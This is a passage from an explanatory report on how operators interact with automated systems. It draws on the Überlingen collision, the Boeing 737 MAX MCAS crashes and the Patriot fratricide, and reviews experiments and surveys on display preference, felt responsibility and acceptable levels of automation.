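Both crews were following their training, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean the controller had priority. The Boeing operator's manual clearly told pilots to follow TCAS.

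The same conflict had nearly caused a far worse accident in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its TCAS then commanded a climb, but the crew kept descending towards a DC-10 whose TCAS had commanded a descent. The 747 dived beneath the DC-10 at the last moment, seriously injuring nine of the more than 400 people aboard the 747. A few weeks after Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide flight rules, received the Japanese investigators' recommendation that pilots always follow TCAS.

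In October 2002, the German investigators asked ICAO to give TCAS commands priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO has since adopted that position, according to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's training website. Engineers also improved TCAS's ability to reverse its commands when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

The rule makes sense because the two TCAS units measure the aircraft's positions directly and coordinate opposite manoeuvres, which a controller can't do in the remaining seconds. But later European radar data showed that pilots did not always follow the rule.

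### The Boeing 737 MAX: an action without a message

The pilots of the 737 MAX first had to work out that a machine was acting, whereas the Patriot and Überlingen crews knew which machine had given them a classification or command.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. These changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. In its original form, this direct execution worked as follows:

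1. MCAS read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors, without comparing them.
2. If the angle was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, it moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds.
3. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser.
4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could act again if the reading was still high.

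The cycle could repeat indefinitely if a sensor was stuck at a high reading. To stop it, pilots had to use two cut-out switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019). The captain's control column shook throughout the flight to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and other warnings showed that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

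Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. It expected crews to recognise a runaway stabiliser, a known fault with a standard procedure that includes the cut-out switches. But several things made the fault harder to recognise. The procedure described continuous movement, while MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently. Another automatic function regularly moves the stabiliser in normal flight, so movement alone isn't alarming. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts automatic nose-down movement, but it did not interrupt MCAS. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors didn't work on most of the fleet, including this aircraft, because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional gauge.

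In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to unintended MCAS activation within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended activation had left out the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. The tests therefore measured how pilots handled a moving stabiliser, but not whether they could recognise it among several alarms.

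### Knowing about the function was not enough

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines what a false sensor reading could do and reminded pilots of the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used those switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but they couldn't turn it because the aircraft was flying too fast, with the engines still at take-off power. The stabiliser motor was later reactivated, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

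Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2022) attributed it to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS played a central part but objected that the report didn't adequately cover the crew's performance, including their control of speed. Both positions are consistent with a design that required the crew to diagnose the problem correctly and then left them little time to act.

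Before allowing the MAX to fly again in the United States in November 2020, the FAA required changes to the function and to what pilots know about it:

- MCAS compares both sensors, and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column alone.
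- The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every aircraft.
- Pilots train for MCAS and related failures in a simulator.

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. Switching MCAS off when its sensors disagree is sensible because airline pilots rarely fly in the conditions it was designed for. Switching off an automatic brake whenever its sensors disagreed would remove much more protection. European regulators also allowed crews to silence a false stall warning, which made the other cues easier to notice.

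### Different failures, opposite remedies

| Case | What went wrong | Main remedy | Cost or limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Crews accepted or unintentionally acted on a wrong classification | More checking and tighter control over firing | May be too slow against ballistic missiles |
| Überlingen | Two crews obeyed conflicting commands | TCAS takes priority | Pilots have less freedom to reject a wrong command |
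| 737 MAX | Crews could not readily identify what was moving the stabiliser | Compared sensors, weaker authority, a working alert | The function is unavailable when the sensors disagree |

The Patriot case suggests that operators should question the machine more, because other units had better information and could have told the crew that friendly aircraft were returning. At Überlingen, nobody outside the two cockpits knew which manoeuvres the TCAS units had coordinated, so that accident suggests obeying the machine sooner. A general instruction to trust or distrust automation would have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

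The ability to stop the machine also helped much less than its designers expected. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready could have kept them on standby, and the Lion Air pilots could have used the cut-out switches. Neither safeguard worked, because operators had to know what the machine was about to do, or was already doing, to use it. When a system acts directly, a message that names the action and the reason, such as "nose down: high angle of attack, left sensor only", may therefore be as important as the switch that stops it.

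### How often the same arrangement worked

Investigators start from an accident, so they can't say how often the same format led to a good decision. In the 2003 war, US Patriot units fired at 11 targets and hit friendly aircraft twice, an error rate of 18% for decisions to fire. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so the risk of a Patriot shooting down a friendly flight was about one in 20,500. To judge how well people catch wrong classifications, one would also need to know how often a crew noticed one and held fire, which neither figure includes.

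Investigators know of three flights on which a faulty sensor activated MCAS, and two of those flights ended in crashes. On the third, the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before its crash, a crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit used the cut-out switches and landed safely. Their fault report did not mention the switches or the continuous stall warning, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned of them. When successful recoveries leave so little trace, even a well-kept accident record would overstate how often operators fail.

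Knowing the outcome also makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command post, saying he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this judgment hindsight, and Central Command eventually decided against discipline, as The Washington Post reported. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

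A case report also cannot show what would have happened with another format for presenting decisions. Requiring approval for every launch might have saved the F/A-18, but it might also have let through some of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, none of which caused any damage or loss of life among coalition forces.

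## What operators prefer and how responsible they feel

Asking operators which display they like is much easier than staging failures in a simulator, but their answers show how good a display is only if people prefer the one they perform better with. In the 2025 vehicle experiment, students chose better vehicles with recommendations and also rated the system slightly more usable. In a study of helicopter pilots, however, preference did not match performance.

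### Pilots who liked the worse display

Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, tested eight helicopter pilots in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The pilots had to fly between targets by the shortest route that avoided bad weather, with limited reserve fuel for detours. Each pilot flew two courses with each of three displays:

- The baseline display was a map of the targets and the bad weather.
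- The advisory display added a recommended route and the extra distance it required.
- The constraint display marked every point where the pilot could make a single turn and still avoid the weather. Rings showed how much distance each turning point would add, and the pilot chose among them.

The advisory display recommended a route, while the other two displays showed information. The computer behind the advisory and constraint displays evaluated only routes with one turn, and the researchers created two situations that it handled badly. In one, the shortest route needed two turns to pass through a gap between two weather areas. In the other, a new weather area appeared on the map but was left out of the computer's calculations, so the advisory display recommended flying straight through it. The shortest safe route was on the other side.

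| Pilots who chose the best route | Baseline | Advisory | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between weather areas | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New weather area | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Both situations | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The difference between displays was statistically significant for the gap but not for the new weather area. No pilot followed the bad advice into the weather, but half flew around the new area on the side the advice favoured, so a route they had rejected still seems to have influenced them.

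Even so, the advisory display received the highest ratings overall. The questionnaire asked pilots how confident they felt using each display, and the analysis covered seven of the eight. The ratings did not differ significantly when there was no new weather. When there was new weather, the advisory display kept its high rating although the pilots knew its route was wrong, and the baseline display's rating tended to fall although all its information was still correct.

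One explanation is that most pilots didn't realise they had chosen badly. A pilot who flies around both weather areas still arrives, and the display doesn't show that there was a shorter way. Only a few noticed during the flight, including one who asked aloud why they had not gone through the middle. Ratings of situation awareness have the same weakness, because people can't report what they didn't notice.

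Pilots may also have valued having less to think about, because flying a helicopter by hand is demanding. But workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays, so this explanation has little direct support.

The pilots' preference for the advisory display was partly justified. On the course with the gap, they never overestimated how much of the course their fuel would cover when using it, compared with four times with the baseline display and five with the constraint display, out of 14 predictions each. The table also covers only situations in which the advice was poor. If these made up 5% of flights between targets, pilots using the advisory display would need to choose the best route only about 2.6 percentage points more often on the other 95% to match the baseline overall. A pilot who expects mostly ordinary flights could reasonably prefer it. The ratings are most misleading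 about the rare difficult cases, where a designer most needs to know how the display performs.

Pilots found the constraint display hard to learn and said it left them too much to work out. Their decisions with it were no better than with the plain map, which supports their complaint.

### How a single option feels

The pilots could always ignore the advice, but *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a system removes the alternatives. Its 274 online participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each video ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or strong wind, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action.

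The screen always listed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Depending on their group, participants could select one, two, four or all six, and the rest were greyed out because the simulated AI did not recommend them. Participants with one option could only approve it or let the drone crash, so their condition was very close to execution on approval.

People with one option made the fastest and most accurate decisions, and they reported a lower workload than those with four or six. The accuracy result was built into the design. In the first nine videos, the action that saved the drone was always selectable, so any click was correct when there was only one option. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would cope with a single wrong option.

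The study is more informative about how people felt. People with one option felt less autonomous than those in every other group, and found the task less meaningful than those with two or six options. The gap widened with experience. The next table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale, calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

| | After 1 decision | After 9 decisions |
|---|---|---|
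| Autonomy, one option | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Autonomy, six options | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Meaningfulness, one option | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Meaningfulness, six options | 5.3 | 5.4 |

The number of options did not affect how motivated participants said they were, perhaps because they used the system for only about ten minutes. Someone who approves a machine's decisions for years might react more strongly.

Two options restored most of the sense of control, and adding more brought no clear further benefit. Designers could therefore remove the worst actions without making operators feel useless. But Faas and colleagues warn that designers could offer pseudo-choices, which make people feel in control without letting them change anything important. A high autonomy rating is thus poor evidence that operators have real influence.

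Among participants with at least two options, accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each additional point on the autonomy scale. This doesn't show that feeling autonomous improves decisions, because participants learned after every choice whether they had saved the drone, and repeated success may have made them feel more in control.

### Felt responsibility and actual influence

A feeling of control can be compared with how much a person really influenced the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, did this with their responsibility score, which is low when the machine's output largely determines the final action. They compared three quantities:

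- Theoretical responsibility is the score of a perfectly rational person who knows how good the machine is.
- Measured responsibility is the score calculated from what people actually did.
- Felt responsibility is people's own rating of how much they contributed, on a seven-point scale.

In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors. They used the height of a rectangle to judge whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automated aid's verdict. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half the students and hard for the others. Every student worked with both an accurate and a less accurate aid.

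A second experiment gave 30 students the hard task and two accurate aids. One aid weighted missed defects and false alarms the same way the students' scoring did. The other had a much lower threshold for calling an item defective, so it caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65% of the good items.

| Student's task and aid | Theoretical | Measured | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, less accurate aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
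| Easy task, accurate aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard task, less accurate aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, accurate aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Hard task, accurate aid (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard task, accurate aid with low threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Measured responsibility was much higher than it should have been when students had the hard task and an accurate aid with a suitable threshold. They should have almost always followed the aid, but they gave their own judgement too much weight. The combined sensitivity of student and aid was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so the students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. They noticed that the aid was good, and students with the hard task rated their own ability lower than the other students rated theirs, but they did not adjust enough.

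Felt responsibility rose and fell with measured responsibility, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six conditions. With the accurate aid, students on the hard task felt more responsible than a rational person in their position would have been, mainly because they had taken more of the decision on themselves. They misjudged how much they should contribute, but they seem to have had a fairly good idea of how much they were contributing.

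The correlation doesn't prove that people judge their influence correctly in absolute terms, because a rating of 2.5 out of 7 can't be converted into a percentage. Felt responsibility also depended more on how good students thought the aid was than on their measured contribution. The students learned after every item whether they had been right, which helped them judge the aid. An operator who seldom learns the outcome, such as a judge who jails a defendant, could easily misjudge both the aid and their own influence.

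These ratings concern how much the human contributed, which is different from whether the human is accountable. When Douer and Meyer asked whether a human using the aid "remains responsible for the classification process", average agreement was between 4.0 and 5.9 out of 7, even where a rational person would have contributed only 12%. People may accept that a human should be accountable for a decision without believing that the human had much effect on it.

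### What people would let a machine do

Surveys can reach far more people than experiments, but they usually ask about systems the respondents have never used. *Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) surveyed 269 people in Lithuania, where judges did not use AI directly. About a fifth worked in law, and about half had some experience of courts, only two of them as judges. The survey therefore mostly records how decisions look to the people they affect or to the lawyers who argue the cases.

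The survey applied the four-stage model of automation to a judge's work, from gathering information to carrying out the decision. For each stage, respondents picked the level of automation, from none to full, that they thought would best ensure a fair verdict.

Respondents accepted the most automation in gathering information, where 40% chose the middle of the five levels. At that level, the computer collects and displays material and highlights what is relevant. For each of the other stages, the most common choice was one level lower. For carrying out the decision, that meant the computer acts once a person approves. Legal professionals wanted even less automation at that stage, which could reflect their experience of courts or an interest in protecting their work.

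Respondents did not distinguish significantly between automated analysis and automated choice, although the same difference, between displaying information and recommending an action, mattered a great deal in the icing and targeting experiments. They were relatively comfortable with automated searching, which Barysė and Sarel suggest may be explained by familiarity with search engines. That comfort may be misplaced, since a system that decides which documents to highlight can steer a judge without recommending anything.

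Professionals' accounts of their own work can also be an incomplete guide to what they need. In the survey of 386 regional-airline pilots, Bragg and colleagues asked about attitudes to highly autonomous control, but the findings they present concern icing. The pilots' habit of looking for ice works only if they already have a reason to look, but the worst encounters they described began suddenly, and the aircraft's performance quickly deteriorated. Few mentioned other clues, such as a loss of airspeed or unusual trim adjustments by the autopilot. Giving these pilots only a better view of the wing would support their habit without solving the problem they described.

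### Why preference still matters

An aid can't help an operator who ignores it or switches it off. Bragg and colleagues note that pilots with a negative attitude to modern technology may disregard useful information, and many drivers turn off their lane-keeping systems. The benefit of an optional aid is roughly its benefit when used multiplied by how often people use it. For example, an aid that would prevent 10 errors per 1,000 decisions if operators always used it prevents only 5 if they use it half the time, while one that would prevent 7 prevents 6.3 if they use it 90% of the time.

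People who can't switch a system off may find other ways around it. Faas and colleagues describe a case study by Strich and others of loan officers whose job had become entering data and telling applicants what an AI system had decided. Some began to manipulate the data to get the result they wanted, so they still influenced decisions, but the system's inputs became less reliable.

Operators' preferences therefore help predict whether they will use a system as its designers intended. They can't replace a test of accuracy, because operators may never discover their mistakes and because an accurate system can still make the work feel pointless.

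Friesen and colleagues advise designers to consider what pilots knew about their own performance when they rated a display. Designers could ask for ratings twice, once after the flight and again after showing pilots the routes they had missed. If the advisory display's rating fell, the first rating had depended on pilots not knowing about their errors. If it stayed high, the pilots were knowingly accepting some longer routes for convenience, which may be reasonable when a mistake adds only a few kilometres' worth of fuel.
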